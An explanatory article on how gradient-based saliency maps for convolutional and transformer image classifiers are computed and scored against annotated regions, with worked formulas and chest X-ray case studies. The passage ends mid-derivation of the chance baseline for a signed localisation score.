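# The reliability of gradient-based saliency maps in convolutional and transformer image models of different sizes

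## What a saliency map is and what makes it reliable

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array that scores each pixel or patch of an image by its importance to one output of a model. Gradient-based methods compute these scores from the model's gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Software usually displays the array as a coloured heatmap over the image. Developers of medical classifiers offer these heatmaps as a safeguard, meant to help clinicians notice when a prediction rests on the wrong part of the image.

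*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) examined gradient maps for chest X-rays that a network had correctly classified as showing COVID-19. The maps marked clinically relevant areas, but also heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations on the film. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a lung disease classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correctly classified X-rays and saw attention to artefacts in 9%.

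When a network gives the right answer but the heatmap highlights the wrong place, there are two possible explanations. The network may be using the wires and tubes, which very ill patients are more likely to have. The map is then accurate, but the network is relying on the wrong evidence. Alternatively, the network may be using the lungs, and the map is wrong. The heatmap alone cannot show which explanation is correct. *AttributionLab* (2023), a paper on testing attribution methods, describes the reverse problem, in which viewers tend to accept a heatmap that falls on the expected object, although the network may be using something else.

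Testing whether a saliency map is right requires an experiment on the model. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network on COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays from different sources. Their gradient-based maps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters on an X-ray that tell left from right. In one positive image, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This divided the model's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one (changes in log odds of −5.63 and +13.85). Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The maps were right about the markers. The fault was in the model, which lost half of its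 predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Because the swap figures come from a single pair of images, they show that the model used the markers but not how often it did.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to the images with a positive label. Only the artefact predicted the label. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy, which was possible only by relying on the artefact. A correct map would place nearly all its attribution in the area that the artefact changes. None of the five methods they tested, including the plain gradient, did so consistently. The best method placed 69% of its attribution there on average, in an area that already covered 40% of the image.

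The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its model learned to associate a small white square in the corner with the class "automobile". On images with the square, the highest-scored pixel fell inside it 96% of the time for the plain gradient map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM, a gradient method that draws a coarser map from the network's last layers. The two findings are compatible because a map can peak on an artefact and still scatter most of its attribution elsewhere. A bright square in a known corner is also among the easiest artefacts to find.

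### From pixels to a class score

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 50,176 numbers. An image classifier passes them through a series of layers, which combine their inputs using weights learned in training and apply simple nonlinear functions to the results. The final output is one number per class, called a logit, which is the model's raw score for that class before conversion to a probability. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks that turn a chest X-ray into 14 logits, one for each of 14 findings such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. A patient can have several findings at once, so the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts each logit z to a separate probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. When an image can belong to only one class,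 a function called softmax converts all the logits together so that the probabilities add up to one.

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes as that pixel changes and all the others stay fixed. If the gradient is 0.8, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.008. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the logit through the layers to compute this rate for every pixel at once, and the computation it needs is proportional to that of an ordinary prediction. The simplest saliency map displays the size of each rate; other methods average, accumulate or reweight the gradients.

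The gradient is an exact property of the model, but, as Zhou and colleagues argue, the step from "the logit is sensitive to this pixel" to "this pixel is important" needs justification. A pixel can have either property without the other. *Chester* (2019), which describes a chest X-ray system that displays gradient maps, notes that the gradient is high beside a nodule as well as on it, because the neighbouring pixels affect how much the nodule counts. Even a correctly computed map may therefore extend past the edge of a lesion. The gradient can also be close to zero on a nodule that matters to the prediction. This happens when the logit has levelled off, so that making the nodule slightly fainter would not change the logit, although removing the nodule would change the prediction.

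### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, and its responses form a feature map, a grid that shows where the pattern occurs. Later layers apply more filters to these grids, which shrink as the patterns become larger and more abstract. In the CNN that Chapagai and colleagues trained, a 320-by-320-pixel X-ray becomes a 10-by-10 grid with 1,024 features at each position. Up to this point, every value corresponds to a place in the image. The network then averages each feature over the grid, which removes the location, and a final layer combines the 1,024 averages into the 14 logits.

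A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector of numbers. The transformer in the same study divides the X-ray into 400 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which become 400 tokens of 768 numbers each. It adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch and is the only token used after the last layer to produce the logits. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weighted mixture of the information in all the tokens, with weights that depend on their contents. Opposite corners of the image can therefore influence each other from the first layer on, whereas in a CNN a pixel's influence spreads gradually. A token in a late layer may also no longer describe the patch it started from, which complicates any method that builds a map from the late layers.

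Three families of models recur in the experiments on size. ResNets are CNNs in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input, a shortcut that makes very deep networks trainable. DenseNets are CNNs in which each layer receives the outputs of all the earlier layers in its block. In both, the number in the name counts the layers. For ViTs the letter stands for "base" or "large", and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. Model size here means the number of trainable parameters, for which Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, give these figures:

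| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 6.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 11.2 |
| DenseNet-169 | CNN | 12.5 |
| DenseNet-201 | CNN | 18.1 |
| ResNet-34 | CNN | 21.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 23.5 |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 42.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 85.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT | 302.8 |

The largest model has about 44 times as many parameters as the smallest. Deeper models do not always have more parameters. DenseNet-121, for example, has more than six times as many layers as ResNet-18 but fewer parameters.

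Models also differ in their pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset before they learn their specific task. Cedro and Chlebus trained seven of their CNNs from scratch on datasets of roughly 4,000 to 12,000 images, but both of their ViTs had been pretrained on more than 14 million images. When a ViT's maps differ from those of a CNN trained from scratch, the cause may be the architecture, the size or the pretraining.

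### Localisation, faithfulness and stability

People who call a saliency map reliable may mean any of three things. Localisation is the degree to which the map's high scores fall inside a region people have marked as relevant. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the model's output depends on. Stability is how little the map changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same.

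Localisation is the easiest to measure when annotations are available. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether the peak of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for a finding. It did in 57.5% of cases for their CNN, a DenseNet-121, and in 38.1% for their ViT-B/16. Other radiologists, marking one point each, succeeded in 88.8%. As with the heatmap on the wires, a low score may be due to a fault in either the map or the model. A high score doesn't prove that the model's answer is correct. When the DenseNet-121 wrongly reported a finding, its map was typically about as concentrated on the chest as when it was right. The researchers' explanation is that a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence for the finding, which also lies in the chest.

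Faithfulness does not depend on what people consider relevant. The maps that highlighted laterality markers in the COVID-19 study localised badly but were faithful about the markers, and they were the useful ones for anyone auditing that model. Testing faithfulness requires changing something and observing the output, because a striking picture of a model's internal activity can mislead. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a ViT-B/16, which has 144 attention heads, the units that compute its attention weights. They found that one head concentrated on text in the corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they switched off the same head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the predicted label changed in 4.9% of those 123 images and 5.2% of the rest. They conclude that other parts of the network carry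 the same information, but the result fits equally well with a head that has little bearing on the diagnosis. Attention weights are not gradients, but the same caution applies to any map that nobody has checked against the output.

*The Weighting Game* (Raatikainen and Rahtu, 2022) measures stability by zooming and shifting an image slightly, computing a new map, and correlating it with the original map, zoomed and shifted in the same way. If the method is stable, the two maps nearly match. Stability is useful only alongside the other two properties, because a map that never changes is perfectly stable but carries no information about the image.

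The same map can do well on one property and badly on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared attribution methods on 1,000 photographs. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box around the object in 93% of images on the transformer ViT-B/16, close to the 98% on ResNet-50. But the map was far less stable under small changes to the input on the transformer, with an average sensitivity of 1.94 against 0.27, where lower is better. Attention rollout, a method that traces attention weights through the layers, showed the reverse pattern on the same transformer. Its sensitivity was only 0.09, but its peak fell inside the box in 64% of images, barely more than the roughly 61% expected for a random point. That high baseline also makes Grad-CAM's 93% less impressive. The boxes were large and mostly central, so a map could score well by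 favouring the middle of the picture.

### Two expectations about model size

Cedro and Chlebus describe equally good reasons to expect larger models to give better or worse saliency maps. The case for better maps is that a model with more capacity learns more meaningful features, such as the outline of an organ rather than a patch of texture. If the model's logit depends on the organ, a faithful map should highlight the organ, so localisation should improve with size.

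The pessimistic view is based on how backpropagation computes the gradient, which is by multiplying together the effects of all the layers between the logit and the pixel. In a typical CNN, each unit passes on positive signals and blocks the rest, so a small change in the image switches some units on or off. With more layers, more units switch, and the gradient can then change abruptly between two almost identical images, or between neighbouring pixels, which makes the map speckled. It is uncertain how far this applies to the models in the table, because ResNets have shortcuts that give the gradient a route around the switching units, and ViTs have both shortcuts and smoother nonlinear functions.

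The two views can both be true. A large model might depend on the right region but have a gradient too noisy to show it, in which case smoothing the gradient would recover a good map. The optimistic view also assumes that extra capacity goes into learning the right features, which ordinary training does not guarantee when a shortcut predicts the label just as well. Using a simple model does not prevent this problem either. When DeGrave and colleagues replaced their network with a logistic regression on fixed image features, performance fell at least as much at new hospitals.

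The arguments also depend on different quantities, since noise should grow with depth, while capacity depends more on the number of parameters. Within a model family, depth and parameter count rise together, so the arguments lead to opposite predictions. Across families, the predictions may agree. For example, ResNet-34 has slightly more parameters than DenseNet-201 and about a sixth as many layers, so both arguments imply that ResNet-34's maps should be more reliable.

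## Computing a gradient saliency map

Every gradient method starts from a trained network, an image and one output, and leaves the network unchanged. In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, z is the logit under study, and ∂z/∂xᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which z changes with xᵢ.

### Plain gradient and input times gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear model, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradients. The method runs the image forward through the network, backpropagates from the logit to the pixels, and keeps the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour channels:

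score of a pixel = max over channels of |∂z/∂xᵢ|

This takes one forward and one backward pass. The score measures sensitivity, not how much the pixel contributed to the logit's present value.

Input times gradient comes closer to a contribution:

score = xᵢ × ∂z/∂xᵢ

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar et al., 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input fell to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, where pixel i adds wᵢxᵢ to the logit, but it can be far off in a deep network, because the slope at the current input can change as the input falls to zero. Gradient × input takes the same amount of computation as the plain gradient.

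The 2016 paper found the multiplied maps substantially better than plain ones. Part of the improvement may come from the photograph itself. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that a sharp edge in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. They also note that pixels with a value of zero always score zero. If black is zero, the map for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

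### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Both methods fail when the output has levelled off, a problem known as saturation. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the point (1, 1). The inputs sum to 2, so a slight change in either leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore zero, and so are both products of input and gradient. Yet the output would fall from 1 to 0 if both inputs were set to zero. Removing one input at a time does not reveal this effect either, because f(0, 1) and f(1, 0) are both still 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small network that computes this function.

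Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients as a remedy. The user chooses a baseline x′, an image that represents the absence of any signal, often a black one. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image and accumulates the gradients on the way:

score = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂xᵢ dt, with the gradient taken at x′ + t(x − x′)

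In the example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t), where the inputs sum to 2t. The gradient for each input is 1 until t reaches 0.5, and zero after that. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each input, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 1 − 0, leaves 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the change in the output.

In general, the scores sum to z(x) − z(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. As t goes from 0 to 1, pixel i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the logit changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂z/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate over t gives the total change in the logit, z(x) − z(x′). Integrating each term of the sum separately gives the pixels' scores, so the scores add up to that change.

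Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the true change in output, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum with the true change and adding steps if the two aren't close. In the example, the gradient is 1 at only two of five points (t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), so each input scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points, the total is 0.96.

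A matching total shows that the integral is accurate, but not that the map is right, because dividing the change equally among all pixels would also give the correct total. The case for Integrated Gradients therefore depends on further axioms. For example, a pixel that the function does not depend on must score zero, and two networks that compute the same function must receive the same map. The 2017 paper argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that meets such requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under other sets of axioms.

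Reasonable methods can still give different results. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, assigns half to each input, because it averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

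### Averaging over noise and baselines

SmoothGrad addresses noise in the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the gradient at one pixel while they moved from a photograph to a slightly altered copy that looks identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the value at any single point:

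score = average of ∂z/∂xᵢ over n noisy copies of the image

Each copy of the image has fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel. Computing the map takes n forward and backward passes.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) analyses the cause of the fluctuation in a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth nonlinear function. The gradient maps of two images x and y differ by at most max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − y‖, where H″ measures how sharply H bends. If H bends gently and the weights are small, similar images must therefore have similar maps. The bound gives no guarantee for ReLUs, the switching units in a typical CNN, because their output has a sharp corner at zero.

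The original evidence for SmoothGrad was a visual inspection of 200 random images, in which its developers judged its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. A map can look coherent without being faithful, and averaging nearby gradients does little to fix saturation. In the example at (1, 1), noise with σ = 0.2 brings the sum of the inputs below the cap in only about one sample in 5,000, so SmoothGrad would almost always return zero for both inputs.

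GradientSHAP averages over baselines as well. Its name comes from SHAP, a framework that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced for dividing a prediction among input features, and which builds on Shapley values. Computing these exactly for an image would require far too many combinations of pixels, so GradientSHAP approximates them with gradients. According to Captum's *attribution algorithms*, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, the method adds noise to the image, picks a random point on the line between a baseline and the image, and computes the gradient there. It then multiplies the gradient by the difference between image and baseline, repeats the procedure, and averages:

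score = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂z/∂xᵢ over random baselines x′ and random points on the line

The SHAP library's version, called expected gradients, draws the baselines from a background dataset. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which introduced expected gradients, presents this as removing the need to choose a single baseline for Integrated Gradients. The user still has to choose the background images. Without added noise, completeness applies to each baseline separately, so the scores should add up to the image's logit minus the average logit of the baselines.

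The method needs one forward and backward pass per sample, and two runs with few samples can produce visibly different maps. According to Captum's documentation, the approximation to SHAP values assumes that input features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in almost any image, so the link to Shapley values is weak for photographs and X-rays.

### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

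Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the features are most abstract but still have positions. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of feature map k at row i and column j of a grid with N positions. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map:

wₖ = (1/N) × Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

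score at (i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Finally, software enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The computation needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The developers removed negative totals because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class, so a Grad-CAM map cannot show evidence against it. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects too and localised the class less well.

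ResNets and DenseNets average each feature map over the N grid positions and pass the averages to one linear layer. If that layer gives feature k the weight vₖ, the gradient of the logit is vₖ/N at every position, so the Grad-CAM weight wₖ is also vₖ/N. Before negative values are removed, the map therefore shows exactly how much each position contributes to the logit, and these contributions add up to the logit minus the layer's bias. In a network with more layers after the feature maps, such as the older VGG, the weights give only a linear approximation.

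The account is exact for grid positions, but not for pixels. In the chest X-ray network described earlier, each grid cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so the map cannot separate smaller details. A cell's value also depends on pixels outside its square, because each layer mixes neighbouring positions. For a transformer, Nishankar and colleagues rearranged the patch tokens into a grid and applied the same formulas.

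| Method | Passes through the network | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One forward, one backward | Nothing in particular |
| Input times gradient | One forward, one backward | The logit minus a constant, if the model is linear |
| SmoothGrad | n of each, often about 50 | Nothing in particular |
| Integrated Gradients | m of each, usually 20 to 300 | The logit minus the baseline's logit |
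| GradientSHAP | One of each per sample | Roughly the logit minus the baselines' average logit |
| Grad-CAM | One forward, part of one backward | The logit minus a constant, on ResNets and DenseNets before the removal of negative values |

### Choices that alter the map

A saliency map can be computed from the logit of a class or from its probability. Most users differentiate the logit of the predicted class, as Bhusal and colleagues do. For a model with a separate probability p for each finding, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. This factor is the same for every pixel, so it changes the scale of the plain gradient map but not its pattern. At p = 0.999, the gradient of p is about a thousand times smaller than that of the logit. A probability map of a confident prediction can therefore look empty, or show mostly rounding error once software stretches the colours.

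Integrated Gradients is more sensitive to the choice between logit and probability, because the factor varies along the path. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) give the example of a probability that depends on x₁ + x₂. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, x₁ receives a score of 0.5. If both are 100, each receives 0.25, although x₁ now adds twice as much to the logit. They therefore recommend the logit. The probability is the better choice for explaining what changed the prediction itself. With softmax, however, its gradient also depends on the other classes, because a class becomes more probable when the logits of other classes fall.

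**Signed values or magnitudes.** Signed scores separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, and the totals in the table hold only for signed scores. Magnitudes suit the plain gradient on photographs, where the sign often depends on the background. For example, a ball has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients when it is bright on a dark one. Smilkov and colleagues found magnitudes clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and signed values useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. If the choice is wrong, a map of only positive values can leave out parts of the object, and a map of magnitudes can highlight a region that lowered the logit. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) found that signed scores often did better in deletion tests.

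To combine the colour channels into one score per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude, while *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, an article on how baselines affect Integrated Gradients, adds the channels and then takes the absolute value. If a pixel scores +0.5 in red, −0.5 in green and 0 in blue, the maximum is 0.5 and the sum is 0. The maximum therefore shows sensitivity to colour that the sum can cancel out, but adding the channels preserves completeness.

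For an X-ray, the correct way to combine the channel gradients is to sum them. Many pretrained networks take three-channel input, so developers copy the grey image into each channel. Brightening one grey pixel then changes all three copies, so by the chain rule its gradient is the sum of the three channel gradients. If preprocessing divides each channel by a different constant, each gradient must be divided by its channel's constant before summing. Taking the maximum instead would highlight pixels whose channel gradients cancel when summed.

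Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero for the class and contains no signal. A low score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can score zero for "elephant", but the map would then contain traces of the disturbance. Black images and random noise both meet the two conditions for most photographs, but black gives cleaner edges in the map.

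With a black baseline, pixels that are already black score zero, as they do with input times gradient. On a chest X-ray, where healthy lungs are dark, this lowers the scores of much of the region that matters. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, a baseline of zeros represents that average rather than black. The sum check cannot detect a poor baseline. For example, for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 1) gives both inputs a score of zero, and the total correctly matches the output change of zero. Recomputing the map with a second baseline is more informative, because a highlighted region that moves or disappears depends on the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest averaging over several baselines in some cases.

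SmoothGrad's developers preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values, though the best level varied between images. They saw little change beyond 50 samples. Too little noise leaves the map speckled, and too much blurs the object's structure. Noise also pushes pixels outside the valid range, producing values absent from the network's training data. This happens to a fully black or white pixel in half of all samples. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), these out-of-range samples add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion that its experiment put at 12.62%.

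A few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest. Unless software caps the scores before assigning colours, for instance at the 99th percentile, the map may look almost entirely black. Capping changes how the map looks but preserves the ranking of pixels below the cap.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Even with sensible settings, a logit's gradient may contain information that has no bearing on the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove this for classifiers that use softmax, which computes the probability of class i as pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Suppose someone adds the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit. The new probability of class i is

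e^(zᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ + g) = (e^g × e^(zᵢ)) / (e^g × Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) = pᵢ

Adding the same function g of the image to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor e^g cancels. But it also adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit. If g is ten times the brightness of the top-left pixel, that pixel's gradient rises by 10 in the map of every class, although its effect on the probabilities is the same as before.

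The same addition alters input times gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, because they all combine gradients of the logit. It can also alter Grad-CAM, since adding the same set of weights to every class in the last layer of a ResNet shifts all the Grad-CAM weights without changing the probabilities. The argument does not apply to models that compute a separate probability for each finding, like the chest X-ray networks with 14 outputs, because adding g to one of their logits changes the probability.

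The proof shows that two networks can make identical predictions and have different logit maps. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the map is informative. The proof does not show that ordinary training produces a large g, and there is some reason to expect that it does not in the last layer. Under standard gradient descent, the softmax loss's updates to the weights of the different classes sum to zero, so they never change the average of those weights. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls that average towards zero. Optimisers that rescale each weight's update separately, such as Adam, break the exact cancellation.

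Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why the gradients of trained models look meaningful if the predictions don't require them to. They hypothesized that each logit roughly measures how typical the image is of the logit's class. The gradient would then point towards more typical images, and the map would reflect what the network has learned about the data as well as how it classifies images.

To test this, the researchers trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was standard (78.0% accuracy), one had a penalty that made its logits better measures of typicality (72.2%), one had a penalty with the opposite effect (74.9%), and one had a penalty on large gradients (76.6%). They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least for the network whose logits measured typicality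 better and the one with smaller gradients, and most for the network whose logits measured typicality worse.

Part of that advantage could have come from the networks tolerating damaged images better. The researchers therefore used all four sets of maps to choose pixels for the standard network alone. The maps from the two better networks again did best, ahead of the standard network's own maps. This supports the idea that a good-looking gradient map can depend heavily on the data, since otherwise another network's maps should not explain a network better than its own do. The test does not isolate the effect of adding g, because the penalties also changed the predictions.

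Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients, or to use them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties. This advice goes beyond what they proved, but other evidence also supports caution. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, a study of four image benchmarks, found that the gradient magnitudes of standard models may fail badly to highlight task-relevant features.

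Differentiating a difference of logits removes the ambiguity shown in the proof. For two classes a and b, (zₐ + g) − (z_b + g) = zₐ − z_b, so g disappears from the map. Subtracting the average logit of all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues recommended in 2017, has the same effect. This narrows the question to why the network scored a above b, or above the average class. For a network that confuses two bird species, the narrower question is often more useful, because features common to both birds cancel.

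The gradient of a difference of logits can still be misleading. Srinivas and Fleuret show that a fine ripple can change the gradient of the loss greatly while hardly changing the loss, and the same is true of a single logit. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000x₁) to zₐ alone changes that logit by at most 0.001, so the probabilities barely move, but it can change the gradient with respect to x₁ by as much as 1. Subtracting z_b does not remove this change, but averaging gradients does. By completeness, the ripple changes the Integrated Gradients score of x₁ by at most 0.002, if the steps are small enough to follow the ripple. SmoothGrad's noise covers many ripples at once, so their slopes cancel.

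## Scoring a map against an annotated region

A localisation score compares a saliency map with a region that people have marked, such as an infected area of lung or the outline of a cat. The region is stored as a mask, an array with a 1 for every pixel inside the region and a 0 for every pixel outside. Scoring a map requires no further passes through the network, so researchers can score thousands of maps with little compute. The common scores differ mainly in how much of the map they take into account.

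### Peaks, ranks and mass

The pointing game uses only the highest-scored pixel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, devised it to compare maps of crowded scenes. A map is a hit if its peak lies on an object of the named class, and a miss otherwise:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

They computed this for each class and averaged over the classes. Some of their maps were only 7 pixels across before enlargement, so they also accepted a peak within 15 pixels of the object.

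A hit or a miss depends only on where the map peaks, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the map. Raatikainen and Rahtu show two hits, one with 61.6% of its attribution on a zebra and one with only 14.7% on a person. In a third image, the peak falls just outside a horse and counts as a miss, although 64.6% of the attribution is on the horse.

The energy-based pointing game, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, uses the whole map:

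share of mass = sum of the scores inside the region / sum of all scores

A saliency map can be scored by the fraction of its mass, or total attribution, that falls inside the annotated region. The attribution scores must not be negative. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) call this ratio relevance mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. Raatikainen and Rahtu's Weighting Game uses the same ratio with a slightly enlarged mask.

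Arras and colleagues also introduced Relevance Rank Accuracy (RRA), which uses the order of the scores but not their size. If the region has K pixels,

RRA = number of the K highest-scored pixels that lie inside the region / K

For example, if an image has 100 pixels, the region has 20, and 9 of the 20 highest-scored pixels lie inside it, RRA is 9/20 = 0.45. One extreme pixel outside the region can lower RRA by at most 1/K, but it can bring the share of mass inside the region close to zero.

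Cedro and Chlebus proposed Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP) because the other mass scores usually discard the sign of the attribution. DPP rewards positive attribution inside the region and negative attribution outside it:

DPP = ½ × (positive mass inside / all positive mass + negative mass outside / all negative mass)

Suppose a map has a positive mass of 60, with 24 inside the region, and a negative mass of 50, with 42 outside. The two shares are 24/60 = 0.40 and 42/50 = 0.84, so DPP is (0.40 + 0.84)/2 = 0.62.

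Processing the map before scoring can change the result. If a map has one pixel of score 3 inside the region and three pixels of score 1 outside, the share of mass inside is 3/6 = 0.5. Squaring the scores first raises the share to 9/12 = 0.75 but leaves the ranking, and therefore RRA, unchanged. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and reported only the best result for each method. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) rescales each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This doesn't change the share for a Grad-CAM map that already contains zeros. In a signed map running from −1 to 1, it would turn every zero into 0.5 and give the empty background a large share of the mass.

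### What an uninformative map scores

To interpret these scores, we need to know what a map with no spatial information would score. Suppose the region fills a fraction m of the image and the map is unrelated to the region's position. Each of the K highest-scored pixels then has a probability m of lying inside the region. On average mK of them do, so the expected RRA is mK/K = m. The expected share of mass is also m, and so is the expected accuracy of the pointing game without a margin. In the example above, the RRA is 0.45 and the chance level is 0.20.

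For DPP, a fraction m of the positive mass falls inside the region on average, and a fraction 1 − m of the negative mass falls outside. The expected score is (m + 1 − m)/2 = 0.5, whatever the size of the region. If the map has only positive values, as in Grad-CAM, the second term is zero, so the expected score is m/2 and even a perfect map scores only 0.5.

| Score | Uninformative map | Perfect map |
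|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, no margin | m | 1 |
| Share of mass | m | 1 |
| RRA | m | 1 |
| DPP, signed map | 0.5 | 1 |
| DPP, positive values only | m/2 | 0.5 |

Cedro and Chlebus give the last baseline as 0 instead of m/2. But a score of 0 requires every bit of positive attribution to miss the region, which is the worst possible result and not a random one. The correction changes how their Grad-CAM results read:

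| Dataset | Average m | Chance level, m/2 | Grad-CAM DPP across 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.091 | 0.097 to 0.149 |
| Cat and dog photographs | 0.297 | 0.149 | 0.155 to 0.225 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 to 0.010 |

They describe the scores on the pet photographs as clearly above the baseline. An uninformative map would score almost exactly 0.155, so that score looks like a success only when compared with 0. Doubling a positive-only score gives the share of attribution inside the region, so even the best result, 0.225, means that 45% of the attribution fell on an animal filling about 30% of the picture. Differences of a few thousandths from chance mean little, because the average m describes each whole dataset, while the scores come from samples of its test images.

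The DPP baseline for signed maps needs care for another reason. Let a be the share of positive mass inside the region and b the share of negative mass inside it. Then

DPP = (a + 1 − b)/2 = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

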